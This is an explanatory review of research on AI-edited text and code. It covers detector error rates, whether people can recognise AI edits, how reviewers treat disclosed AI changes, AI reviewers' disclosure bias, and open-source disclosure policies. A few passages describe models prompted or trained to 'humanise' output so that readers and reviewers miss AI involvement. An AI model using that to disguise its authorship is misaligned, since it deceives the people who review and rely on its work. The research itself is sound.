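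Detectors could be especially likely to wrongly flag people writing in a second language. An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups, and neither Thai and colleagues nor Shan and colleagues report separate rates for these writers. Suppose they make up a tenth of a university's students, and a detector wrongly flags 23% of their essays but only 3% of everyone else's. The overall rate would be only 5% (0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3%). To find such a difference, a university would need to test the detector on work its own students had written without AI and report the rate for each group.

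These writers may also have more reason to ask a model for corrections, and the model may rewrite much more than the grammar, as GPT-4o-mini did in the study by Uluslu and colleagues. A detector may correctly flag such an essay as AI-edited, but this doesn't show that the learner wanted a rewrite or that the ideas came from the model. Bao and colleagues warn that MixDetect's results may vary with language and writing style and shouldn't be the sole basis for a judgement about misconduct.

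### How many flags are wrong

Even a good average detection rate doesn't show how likely it is that a flagged text involved AI. That also depends on how common AI editing is among the texts being checked:

share of flags that are wrong = human texts flagged ÷ all texts flagged

Take the small EditLens model's detection rate of about 91% and false positive rate of 5%, and suppose someone checks 1,000 texts.

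| AI-edited texts in the 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 182 | 40 | 18% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |

The detector has the same error rates in the second row as in the first. But there are now 980 human texts, and it wrongly flags 5% of them, or 49, which is more than the total number of AI-edited texts. Someone who treated each flag as proof would be wrong about nearly three in four of the flagged writers.

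A flag is still informative in that case, because it raises the probability of AI editing from 2% to 27%. That could justify asking the writer for earlier drafts, but not penalizing them. The drafts would also show what changed, which no detector can establish from the finished text.

A stricter threshold reduces the problem but makes the detector miss more edited texts. With a false positive rate of 1%, the same model detected 76.0% of edited texts. If 20 of the 1,000 texts are AI-edited, it would correctly flag about 15 and wrongly flag about 10, so 39% of its flags would be wrong. If 200 are AI-edited, only 5% of its flags would be wrong, but it would miss 48 of the edited texts.

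The numbers are worse for light editing. EditLens detected about 47% of texts with an edit distance of up to 0.2. If that rate held at a 5% false positive rate and only 20 of the 1,000 texts were AI-edited, the detector would correctly flag nine texts and wrongly flag 49, so about 84% of its flags would be wrong.

### Measuring AI use across many texts

Someone studying a large collection doesn't have to know which flags are wrong. If the detection rate and the false positive rate are known, the true share of AI-edited or AI-generated texts follows from the share flagged:

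true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language web pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through the same small EditLens model that Shan and colleagues tested, and counted a page as showing signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing if it scored at least 0.2. In July 2026, 10% of pages met that threshold.

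The model flagged about 1% of pages in the older snapshots, collected before ChatGPT's release. Nearly all of those flags must be wrong, so the false positive rate was about 1%. If that rate still holds and the detection rate is 91%, the true share for July 2026 is (10 − 1) ÷ (91 − 1), or 10%. With a detection rate of only 70%, it would be 13%. The detection rate for web pages isn't known, but the conclusion that AI text has become much more common doesn't depend on its exact value.

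Of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% were flagged. This figure is less representative because only 10% to 15% of pages had a readable date, and Pew Research Center notes that those pages are not a random sample of the web.

The researchers also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram 3.3, the company's commercial detector. Both detectors showed AI text increasing, and they agreed on 96% of pages, mostly easy cases that both called human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.61. If the two detectors flagged similar shares of pages, these figures imply that they disagreed on about half of the pages that at least one of them flagged. Disagreements in opposite directions largely cancel out in a total, but the verdict on a particular author's page can still depend on which detector is used.

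The reliability of a flag also varies by type of site. On .com pages, the share flagged rose from about 1% before ChatGPT to just over 9% in the first half of 2026, so roughly one flag in nine would be wrong if the false positive rate had not changed. On .edu pages, the share rose only from about 0.5% to 1%, so around half of the flags would be wrong on the same assumption, though the latest samples include only about 16 flagged .edu pages.

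## Whether people can recognise AI-edited work

Many people judge where a text came from without software. A teacher may think an essay sounds like a chatbot, or a maintainer may suspect that a contributor didn't write a patch by hand. Some readers are very good at recognising articles that a model wrote from scratch, but there is much less evidence that anyone can recognise AI edits, which may leave most of a person's words in place.

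### Expert and non-expert readers

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read 300 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or a model had written each one. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A model wrote the other half, each from the title and subtitle of one of the published articles. The readers worked in batches of 60 and got no feedback on their answers.

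Five people read the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the AI articles. Four of them did not use language models for writing. They detected 57% of the AI articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI, so they did little better than guessing. Their average confidence was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The fifth, a freelance editor who worked on AI-generated text every day, made two mistakes in 60 articles.

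The researchers then recruited ten more people who often used language models and had worked as writers or editors. Each first judged five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. Five passed this trial and went on to the full batch, where four of them reached the required 90%. These four and the freelance editor became the study's "experts".

Half of the recruits with the right background failed the trial, so frequent use of language models is not enough to make someone an expert, although five difficult articles make a short test. The experts' results on the first batch (93% detected, about 3% wrongly flagged) are partly due to selection, because the researchers used those same articles to choose the experts. The other four batches, which are a fairer test, contained articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased articles by GPT-4o, and two sets by o1-pro, a reasoning model from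 late 2024. For the last set, the researchers "humanised" the articles by telling o1-pro to avoid the clues the experts had been using.

| Reader | AI articles detected, all batches | Human articles flagged, all batches | AI articles detected, humanised batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 90.0% |
| Expert 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 86.7% |
| Expert 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Expert 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 100% |
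| Expert 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 93.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |

The experts each misjudged about 9% of the articles on average, but their majority vote misjudged only one of the 300. Voting helps when readers are usually right and make different mistakes. If five readers are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will misjudge an article only 0.9% of the time. Voting doesn't help readers who are wrong half the time, because their majority is also wrong half the time.

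The experts seldom misjudged the same articles because they looked for different things. One noticed that GPT-4o kept naming people Emily or Sarah, while another checked whether quotations sounded like real speech. Expert 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro used plenty of both. Expert 3 detected only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of its humanised ones, but was outvoted by the other four experts.

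Vocabulary was the most common clue, mentioned in 53% of the experts' explanations, with "testament" and "crucial" among the words they noticed. Sentence structure came up in 36%, for example when an article kept listing things in threes. Experts also mentioned grammar (25%) and a lack of originality (24%). Non-experts tended to suspect any fancy word or neutral tone, and they expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the opposite was true. Experts also made mistakes, sometimes flagging a human article because the journalist had used a word like "delve".

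### Newer models and other kinds of text

Few researchers have repeated this kind of test with newer models. The closest example is *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), in which one informed reader judged 120 introductions to research papers, some by people and some by Claude, without knowing how many there were of each. The reader got 108 (90%) right, mistaking six human introductions for Claude's and six of Claude's for human ones. This is close to the average for Russell and colleagues' experts, but it may reflect that reader's ability more than the ability of readers in general. The biomedical experts in Bou and colleagues' study did worse with recent commercial models, misjudging at least a fifth of the pairs of abstracts.

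Knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough to recognise AI-generated text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, covers several tests of professionals. Fiedler and Döpke found that 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. Franke and colleagues found that 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from expert advice. Russell and colleagues' experts knew the models' habits, whereas these professionals knew what good work in their field looked like, which is a standard a model can meet.

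### Edited prose without labels

Few experiments have asked people to recognise AI edits in unlabelled prose. The two most relevant used AI rewrites of whole abstracts, so they don't show whether people can recognise small, local edits.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, started with abstracts of machine learning papers from before ChatGPT. They had the small model Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each abstract and also write a new one from the rest of the paper. Then 33 readers who knew the field guessed which kind of abstract they were reading.

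| Abstract | Called human | Called AI-edited | Called AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 15 | 3 |
| AI-edited | 11 | 18 | 4 |
| AI-generated | 20 | 10 | 3 |

The readers got 35 of 98 right, or 36%, when guessing would give 33%. They correctly identified 18 of the 33 edited abstracts, but they also called 15 of the 32 unedited human abstracts AI-edited. They gave one of the two AI verdicts to 67% of the edited abstracts and 56% of the unedited ones. The margin of error on that difference is roughly 24 percentage points, so readers may have had a modest ability to tell the two apart that the study was too small to detect.

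The readers did even worse on the generated abstracts than on the edited ones, so the results don't show that edits are harder to recognise than generated text. Most participants knew language models well, but Akpinar and colleagues did not select them for skill at this task. An abstract of 150 to 200 words also offers fewer clues than a full article.

One reader thought a human-written abstract came from "a non-English speaker" but then decided that its structure might point to a language model. People writing in a second language may therefore face unfair suspicion from readers as well as from detectors.

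*The Great AI Witch Hunt* (Hadan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier study in which 17 reviewers of human–computer interaction papers rated AI involvement in abstracts from 0 to 10. Human-written abstracts averaged 4.44, Gemini's paraphrases 2.74, and abstracts Gemini had generated 5.12. The reviewers tended to find the paraphrases more human than the originals, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. The prompt had told Gemini to cover the background, research gap, method, results and conclusion in that order, and reviewers may have taken this structure as a sign of an experienced author.

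Software is also less reliable at detecting mixed authorship. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, report that leading models recognised 96% to 99% of fully AI-generated texts, but 77% to 81% of texts in which a model had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas.

Readers' confidence that they can recognise AI writing is weak evidence that they can. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of authors revising abstracts, authors said in 198 of 225 responses that they could tell AI from human writing at least "quite often". These authors edited AI-written abstracts more heavily than the others did, but the difference did not hold up once the researchers accounted for factors such as the authors' confidence and how readable they found the text. In Russell and colleagues' study, non-experts were also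 confident but were wrong about half the time.

### When edited AI text sounds like its editor

People may find it especially hard to notice a model's style in text they have worked on themselves. Baumler and colleagues studied the reverse of AI editing by having 81 people revise drafts by o4-mini for tasks such as wedding vows and apology letters. Participants supplied the details, received a draft of about 150 words and edited it to sound like their own writing. They also wrote other pieces without AI.

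The researchers compared styles with an embedding model trained to give similar embeddings to texts by the same author. Editing moved the drafts towards each participant's own style, but the edited texts were still closer to AI text than to the participant's unassisted writing, by a large margin of 1.43 standard deviations. They also resembled other participants' edited texts more than their own editor's unassisted writing.

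The participants did not seem to notice this. On average, they rated the edited texts just as representative of their style as the pieces they had written alone. Their ratings of individual texts correlated only weakly (0.24) with the measured similarity.

The participants and the style measure could both be right. A writer can judge whether they would use each phrase, while a classifier can use how often each choice appears. Suppose a writer chooses "help" nine times out of ten and "assistance" the tenth time, and a model does the opposite. If each choice is independent, the writer would choose "assistance" all four times in only one in 10,000 texts with four such choices (0.1⁴), while the model would do so in about two in three (0.9⁴). A classifier could therefore correctly conclude that a model probably chose the words in such a text, even though the writer sometimes uses "assistance"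 too and feels that the text sounds like them.

Baumler and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. Participants may have looked for well-known signs of AI, such as em dashes and "delve", and missed others. Or the measure may pick up features that people don't consider part of their personal style. The measure may also have understated the match, because participants did different tasks with and without AI, and a person may write vows differently from apologies.

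No outside readers judged the texts. Someone who knows the writer well, such as the person receiving the vows, might notice something the writer missed. An author's approval is good evidence of reviewer acceptance when the author is the reviewer, but weak evidence of whether others could recognise the AI's involvement.

### Recognising AI code

Developers have also struggled to recognise AI code in a controlled test. In *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024) showed developers short functions written by people and by an early version of ChatGPT. The developers flagged 41% of ChatGPT's functions and 42% of the human ones as AI-written, so they did no better than guessing. Functions that do the same job can be almost identical. In one pair from the researchers' collection, both functions rotated a point, and the main difference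 was that the person wrote out the conversion from degrees to radians while ChatGPT used a built-in function.

That experiment used whole functions, and blind tests with patches are even rarer. METR's blind review reports whether maintainers would merge the patches, not whether they could guess the source. Asking them to guess after each decision would have tested recognition too. Developers also merged Luc Esape's patches, but this doesn't show whether they could recognise the source, because they had been given a false name and photograph.

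Outside experiments, many developers are sure they can recognise AI-generated work. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News discussions of "AI slop", or low-quality AI output. One reviewer said it took five minutes to recognise pull requests of 1,000 to 2,000 lines as "pretty much entirely AI generated". Developers mentioned signs such as emojis in code comments, a comment on every step and wordy code. But they also found AI authorship hard to prove, and one person complained of a comment that "smells like AI but I just can't prove it".

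These reports leave out the cases that reviewers missed. Suppose 40 of 100 pull requests contain AI-written code, and a maintainer recognises the 15 clumsiest. The detection rate is 15/40, or 38%, but AI code may seem easy to spot because all 15 suspicions are correct. The maintainer has no reason to post about the other 25. Wrong suspicions can also go uncorrected, because maintainers may not believe a contributor who denies using AI.

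The posts also overrepresent bad experiences. Baltes and colleagues searched for the phrase "AI slop", so they mostly found people who were already unhappy with AI output, and they don't claim to show how common these experiences are. Reviewers who can recognise a sprawling AI pull request may not recognise a small AI patch. The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, and an AI patch of that size with no emojis or unnecessary comments would give a reviewer far fewer clues.

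### What "detectable by reviewers" has to specify

Anyone who claims that reviewers can or can't detect AI edits has to say which reviewers they mean. In Russell and colleagues' study, experts easily identified GPT-4o articles as AI-generated, while other readers' accuracy on the same articles was close to chance. A test can use typical reviewers or the best available ones, but researchers who use the best should select them on one set of texts and test them on another. All researchers should also say whether one person decides or several vote.

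Human judgement also takes time and money. Russell and colleagues' readers got through eight to 12 articles an hour and were paid $2 for each, so five opinions on an article cost $10. That may be reasonable before accusing a student of misconduct, but few software teams could afford it for every change. One developer in the posts that Baltes and colleagues analysed described a team of six reviewers who received 30 pull requests a day.

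The result also depends on what reviewers can see. Reviewers who see only the finished text have to rely on its style and content, while tracked changes would also show them whether the edits replace whole sentences, as models' edits often do. An editor who has worked with the author for years can compare the text with the author's earlier writing. Training a model to make edits with a more human-like form might remove the clues in the tracked changes but leave the words it overuses, so an edit could pass as human in one setting and be easy to recognise in another.

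A fair test should compare AI-edited essays with essays that people have edited in similar ways. If the comparison essays are unedited, reviewers may only be noticing that someone has tidied the prose. Researchers also have to decide how much AI editing makes a text count as AI prose. Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a model, including some in which only about 2% of the words changed, while Pangram requires a minimum amount of AI editing.

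Any result should include both the detection rate and the false positive rate, since a reviewer who flags everything will detect every AI edit. A complete claim might be that copy editors who use language models every week, given ten minutes and tracked changes, detect at least 80% of AI-edited essays and wrongly flag at most 5% of human-edited ones.

It takes many human texts to show that false accusations are very rare. Russell and colleagues' majority vote flagged none of 150 human articles, but that result is consistent with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 2%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, reviewers would have to judge about 600 human texts without wrongly flagging any.

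## How reviewers judge changes they know were made with AI

Reviewers often know that a change involved AI, because its author discloses it or because it comes from the account of a coding agent, an AI system that can write and submit changes with little supervision. Authors gain from hiding AI use only if reviewers judge the same work more harshly when they know AI was involved. If reviewers do, it matters whether the harshness is prejudice or a reasonable response to lower quality.

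### What reviewers say they do

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. About 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about changes made by human developers, possibly with some AI help, and changes produced mainly by an AI system.

| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
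|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| The size of the change affects my trust | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| I approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| I approve once I can reason through the critical cases myself | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I block approval if part of the change remains unverified | 19.4% | 43.9% |
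| I stop reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

About 65% of respondents initially trusted AI-authored changes less than human-authored ones, 24% trusted both equally, and 11% trusted AI-authored changes more. The typical gap was one step on a scale from very low to very high.

Respondents also based their trust in human-authored and AI-authored changes on different things. For human-authored changes, 77.9% considered the author's track record. For AI-authored changes, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and 32.3% considered the tool's reputation. More respondents considered the size of a change when an AI had written it, so developers have a reason to train models to make small edits even if reviewers know that a model made them.

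Respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests for an AI-authored change than for a human-authored one (65.0% against 52.1%), but less likely to treat passing tests as enough to approve it. Some explained that AI-written tests can be shallow or miss the risky behaviour. About a fifth said they would check an AI-authored change by rewriting part of the difficult logic themselves, compared with 11% for human-authored changes.

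When asked what would most help them review an AI-authored change efficiently, 35.6% of reviewers chose a summary of what the AI had generated and what a person had edited, compared with 11.7% for human-authored changes. Another 33.9% chose a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change", compared with 16.3% for human-authored changes. The share who wanted a named maintenance owner hardly differed (12.6% against 13.8%). Reviewers seem to want a person who understands the change and accepts responsibility for it, which neither an AI label nor a name alone can guarantee.

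These answers are stated judgements, not observed behaviour. Asking about human and AI work side by side may exaggerate the contrast, and people with strong views on AI code may be more likely to respond. However, respondents could report no difference, and 27.6% said they needed about the same evidence for both.

### Who does the extra work

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) analyses further answers from what is evidently the same survey, so its results are not independent confirmation. Respondents said how willing they would be to accept eight types of change without more explanation if the project's automatic checks had passed. For minor cleanup, 86.2% would probably accept a human-authored change and 73.6% an AI-authored one. For refactoring meant to leave behaviour unchanged, the figures were 52.3% and 19.7%, the largest drop among the eight types. For security-sensitive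 code, they were only 8.4% and 5.4%.

A refactoring can pass every test and still change something that no test covers, which may explain the large drop. But these gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI changes always came after the one about human changes and mentioned additional human explanation.

Respondents are cautious partly because AI makes code easier to write but not necessarily easier to review. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 26% described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a major problem. One respondent objected that saving the author ten minutes could take an hour of the reviewer's time. Others said they gave more detailed feedback when a contributor had visibly made an effort, and treated work with little visible human input as something to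 audit.

Only 12.6% of respondents would close a newcomer's pull request that looked like unmodified AI output, while 55.6% would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood it. 82.4% said that a professional response to the first round of feedback strongly influenced their view of a newcomer, but only 23.4% said the same of an active profile on GitHub, which hosts many of these projects.

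Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that a contributor leaves to the reviewer by omitting explanation, testing or a responsible owner. A more human style would not reduce this debt and could make it harder to notice. The most common reason for postponing a review was a vague or generic AI-generated description, which 64.9% selected. A model that learned to write descriptions like an experienced developer's would remove that warning sign even if the contributor did not understand the code.

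*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how reviewers behave in real reviews. It covers 278,790 review conversations, each attached to particular lines of code, from 300 open-source projects. When a human began the review, conversations about human code averaged 1.76 comments, and those about agents' code had 11.8% more, or about one extra comment for every five conversations.

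Much of the extra discussion was with the agents themselves. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to create a separate pull request but turned out to have no way of doing so. Reviewers also asked for clarification less often, in 17% of their opening comments on agents' code compared with 31% on human code. They more often suggested a change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness (32.6% compared with 11.7%). This fits the survey, in which some reviewers said they were blunter and taught less when they thought an AI had written the code.

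The 11.8% can't be attributed to reviewers knowing where the code came from, because agents may have taken on different tasks or written weaker code. A count of comments also doesn't show how long a review took. Zhong and colleagues identified AI code by the account that opened the pull request, so if a developer used AI and submitted the result under their own name, it counted as human-written. The comparison included only 6,519 conversations about agents' code, compared with 116,874 about code classed as human.

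### The same code under different labels

An experiment can isolate the effect of a label by keeping the code the same. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 447 Microsoft software engineers each reviewed four short pieces of code in October and November 2025, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Three contained planted bugs, and an AI had generated the fourth.

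The researchers varied the supposed author's title (Level 1 Engineer or Principal Engineer) and a sentence in the commit message, the note that describes a change. The sentence read either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". Every participant saw all four combinations. The researchers randomly assigned the combinations to the pieces of code, so code quality should not favour any of them.

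The AI sentence made no detectable difference. It lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. A senior title raised competence ratings by 0.18 and ratings of the code by 0.15. Reviewers thought the same code was less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior engineer.

Butler and colleagues compared their null result with an earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent. That penalty would be about 0.28 on the scale used at Microsoft. The Microsoft study had more than a 99% chance of detecting a penalty that large, and its confidence interval rules one out. The interval still includes penalties of up to 0.13, which would be smaller than the effect of the senior title.

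Some participants may not have noticed the AI sentence, which appeared only in the commit message. At least some did, because in optional written feedback they mentioned AI in 28 of 238 comments on work labelled as AI-assisted and in 7 of 236 on the rest. But the title was more prominent, appearing beside the author's name and photo in a header that stayed on the screen, and this may account for some of the difference between the two effects. Participants also rated the code and its author but didn't decide whether to approve the change, which is the behaviour for which survey respondents reported some of the largest differences.

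### Why the survey and the experiment may disagree

The studies may disagree largely because they described AI's role differently. Butler and colleagues' sentence described AI as a tool that had helped a named engineer, who remained responsible for the code. The survey asked about changes that AI had mainly produced, and respondents worried that nobody could explain or maintain them. An earlier study by Huang and colleagues, which Butler and colleagues cite, described the machine as working alone, and participants rejected patches labelled as the machine's work more often than patches labelled as human.

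Familiarity with AI is another possible explanation. Among the Microsoft participants, 97.8% used AI to write code, whereas only 41% of engineers at the Chinese company had adopted the AI tool. The penalty there came from reviewers who had not adopted it. In the survey, however, people who had reviewed more AI-authored changes reported only slightly smaller trust gaps, so experience reviewing AI code may not remove distrust.

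Other experiments complicate both explanations. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on various kinds of work and found that people trusted someone less after they disclosed using AI, even if only for proofreading. Calling AI a tool therefore does not always prevent a penalty. But when Singh and colleagues labelled code revisions as written by a human or an AI and asked 385 developers whether to accept them, the label had no statistically supported effect, according to Rahman and colleagues. Reviewers may therefore report more distrust of AI than they act on.

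A more direct test would show reviewers the same change, labelled as the work of a person, a person using AI, or an agent acting alone, and ask whether they would merge it. Until someone runs that test, the Microsoft result is good evidence that engineers who routinely use AI don't strongly penalise a colleague for disclosing AI assistance, but much weaker evidence about how they would treat a change from an agent that nobody has taken responsibility for.

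### When the reviewer is also an AI

AI reviewers can react to disclosure too. Some academic conferences now use AI in reviewing, and ICLR, a large machine learning conference, requires every paper submitted for 2027 to include a section on how its authors used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) changed only that section in 150 of these papers. The new statements ranged from no AI use, to help with writing, coding or research, to an AI agent planning and running the experiments, to AI doing everything.

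Six AI systems produced 23,652 reviews, and each system rated every version it received two times. Five were language models, and the sixth, Jev, assigns a probability to each possible rating instead of writing text. The table shows how much ratings changed on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with ratings given under a statement that no AI was used. It covers the ratings that researchers requested without a written review.

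| Reviewer | AI helped with writing | AI agent ran the research | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, most likely rating | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

All the drops in the last column are statistically significant. For the agent statement, only the drops for Jev, Sonnet and Argon are significant. No reviewer changed its ratings significantly for writing help, which is closest to AI editing, and neither did those tested on coding or research help. When Flash had to write a review first, its penalty for a fully AI-made paper fell from 4.12 points to 0.51, so the size of a penalty also depends on how users set up the reviewer.

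To see how such penalties could affect acceptance, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers rated highest by a single AI reviewer. They changed one accepted paper's statement to say that an AI agent had run the research. Among the reviewers that penalised this statement, the change raised the paper's chance of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points beyond the increase expected from a second reading alone.

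A small average penalty can greatly increase the chance of rejection if many papers score close to the cut-off. A conference could use the probability-weighted average of Jev's possible ratings instead of the most likely one. This gives 111 different scores instead of at most six. The agent statement lowered this average by only 0.44 points, but it raised the chance of rejection by 77 percentage points because many accepted papers were just above the cut-off.

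Authors who expect such a reviewer have a reason to understate what an AI agent did. But the experiment doesn't show exactly what the reviewers objected to, because the statement that AI did everything was also the only disclosure of AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the content. As in the code survey, a lack of accountability may have mattered as well as the amount of AI work. Leysen and colleagues call the study preliminary, and they used one wording for each level of AI involvement.

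Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether an AI-use statement by itself changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. They cite mixed evidence about other prose. Cheong and colleagues found that people and two language models all rated a news article slightly lower when it disclosed AI help. But in Akpinar and colleagues' study of abstracts, readers who knew which versions were human, AI-edited and AI-generated rated all three higher than readers who had to guess. The informed readers chose the AI-edited version most often.

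### Judging the change, whoever made it

The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR didn't know which ones came from AI, so prejudice against AI cannot explain why they rejected so many, unless they recognised the style. They found that some patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, and that others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. It was therefore reasonable to start with some distrust of code from the models tested, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work after feedback.

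FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is designed to measure reviewer acceptance without having a maintainer read every change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing it and deciding what a change would need for them to merge it.

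The criteria cover whether the change solves the problem, breaks anything else, passes the project's automatic checks, includes meaningful tests, stays within scope and follows the project's conventions. The model's own tests must fail on the original code, because tests that pass there would not have detected the problem. To check scope, graders can limit which files the model may touch and how many lines it may change. These limits depend on what the task needs, not on what a typical human edit looks like.

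Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse any change that failed them. The score for a change is

- 0, if it fails any blocker
- otherwise, the weighted share of the criteria that it meets

Suppose the criteria for a task have a total weight of 10. A change that meets every blocker and criteria worth 7 points scores 70%. A change that meets criteria worth 9 points scores 0 if it fails a blocker, such as a requirement to leave a particular file alone.

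One task asked for a single function to handle all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program printed exactly the same text, so an ordinary test of its output would have missed the problem. The change still failed a blocker, because if a developer later altered the function, only the first line of each multi-line warning would be affected.

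Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores when Cognition introduced the benchmark in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. The 51.8% is an average score, and a mergeable change can score below 100%, so it isn't the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that also combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers.

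The scores depend partly on AI judgement, because language models assess some of the criteria, including readability. Cognition, which also makes a coding agent, Devin, has kept the tasks private to stop models from training on them, and this makes the grading harder for outsiders to check. Lu and colleagues don't report how human programmers score. METR's maintainers refused some human patches too, so a model could fall well short of 100% and still match human contributors.

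Criteria of this kind also can't show whether anyone will take responsibility for a change after it is merged. A patch could meet all of them even if the person who submitted it can't explain how it works. Many of the reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed would want to know that before approving it.

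## Rules for AI edits: labels, style and content

Open-source projects, Wikipedia and the European Union have written rules for AI edits, and each had to decide what counts as evidence. A label records that AI took part, but only if someone chose to add it. Style can suggest AI involvement that nobody disclosed. Checking the content shows whether an edit is accurate and useful, but usually not where it came from.

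### Labels in a project's history

Programmers save their changes in commits, each with a message that describes the change. A trailer is a line at the end of the message with a name and a value:

```
Fix rounding in tax totals

Assisted-By: ExampleTool
```

The contributor can type this line, and some coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, can add one automatically. Some projects prefer "Co-Authored-By", which programmers also use to credit human collaborators, so it lists the AI as an author. "Assisted-By" presents the AI as a tool and leaves the contributor as the author. The choice could affect reviewers' reactions if they are more comfortable with AI as a named person's tool than as an independent worker.

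Git, the program that stores most projects' commits, doesn't check whether a trailer is true, and a contributor can delete the line before submitting the change or never write it. A trailer is still good evidence of AI use, because few people have a reason to invent one, but a missing trailer is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used. If AI helped with 40 of 100 commits and contributors labelled half of those, a quarter of the 80 unlabelled commits would also involve AI. A trailer also applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which of the changed lines the AI wrote.

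Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found 118 with AI policies for contributors. Sixty of the policies welcome AI-assisted work, 32 permit it and 26 discourage or forbid it. Hora and Robbes also count 60 policies (51%) that require contributors to disclose AI help, but the true number is slightly lower because one of these, from the desktop app framework Electron, only encourages disclosure. Four policies state that contributors don't have to disclose AI use, including that of the database ClickHouse, whose maintainers compare AI to a keyboard. The other 54 apparently don't specify either way.

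Even where a project requires disclosure, contributors may not know how much AI use triggers the requirement. Some policies apply only if AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part of the code, or if the contributor used it "meaningfully". A contributor who accepted two suggested lines might honestly think this doesn't count, and a maintainer might disagree.

The maintainers of picoclaw avoid that problem by asking for a statement with every pull request. Contributors choose one of three levels:

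- fully AI-generated, if AI wrote the code and the contributor reviewed and validated it
- mostly AI-generated, if AI produced a draft and the contributor changed it significantly
- mostly human-written, if the contributor led the work and AI made suggestions or played no part

The scale gives a reviewer more information than a yes-or-no answer would. But someone who used no AI has to choose the same level as someone who accepted an AI's edits to their own code, so the scale is least informative about light editing.

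Nobody knows how many contributors follow such policies. Hora and Robbes, who studied the written rules, note that it is unclear whether disclosures actually appear in pull requests and commits. The incentives to disclose vary between projects. The maintainers of Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, promise not to penalize contributors for using AI. The maintainers of the drawing program Aseprite refuse to merge AI code at all, so contributors who disclose AI help are certain to be rejected, while those who hide it still have a chance.

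A project can also judge code by how it looks. The maintainer of the game Mindustry threatens to block anyone who submits a lot of code that is "obviously written by AI". That may stop the clumsiest submissions, but it could also unfairly block a person who writes wordy, heavily commented code. In the test by Xu and colleagues, developers did no better than chance at recognising functions written by ChatGPT.

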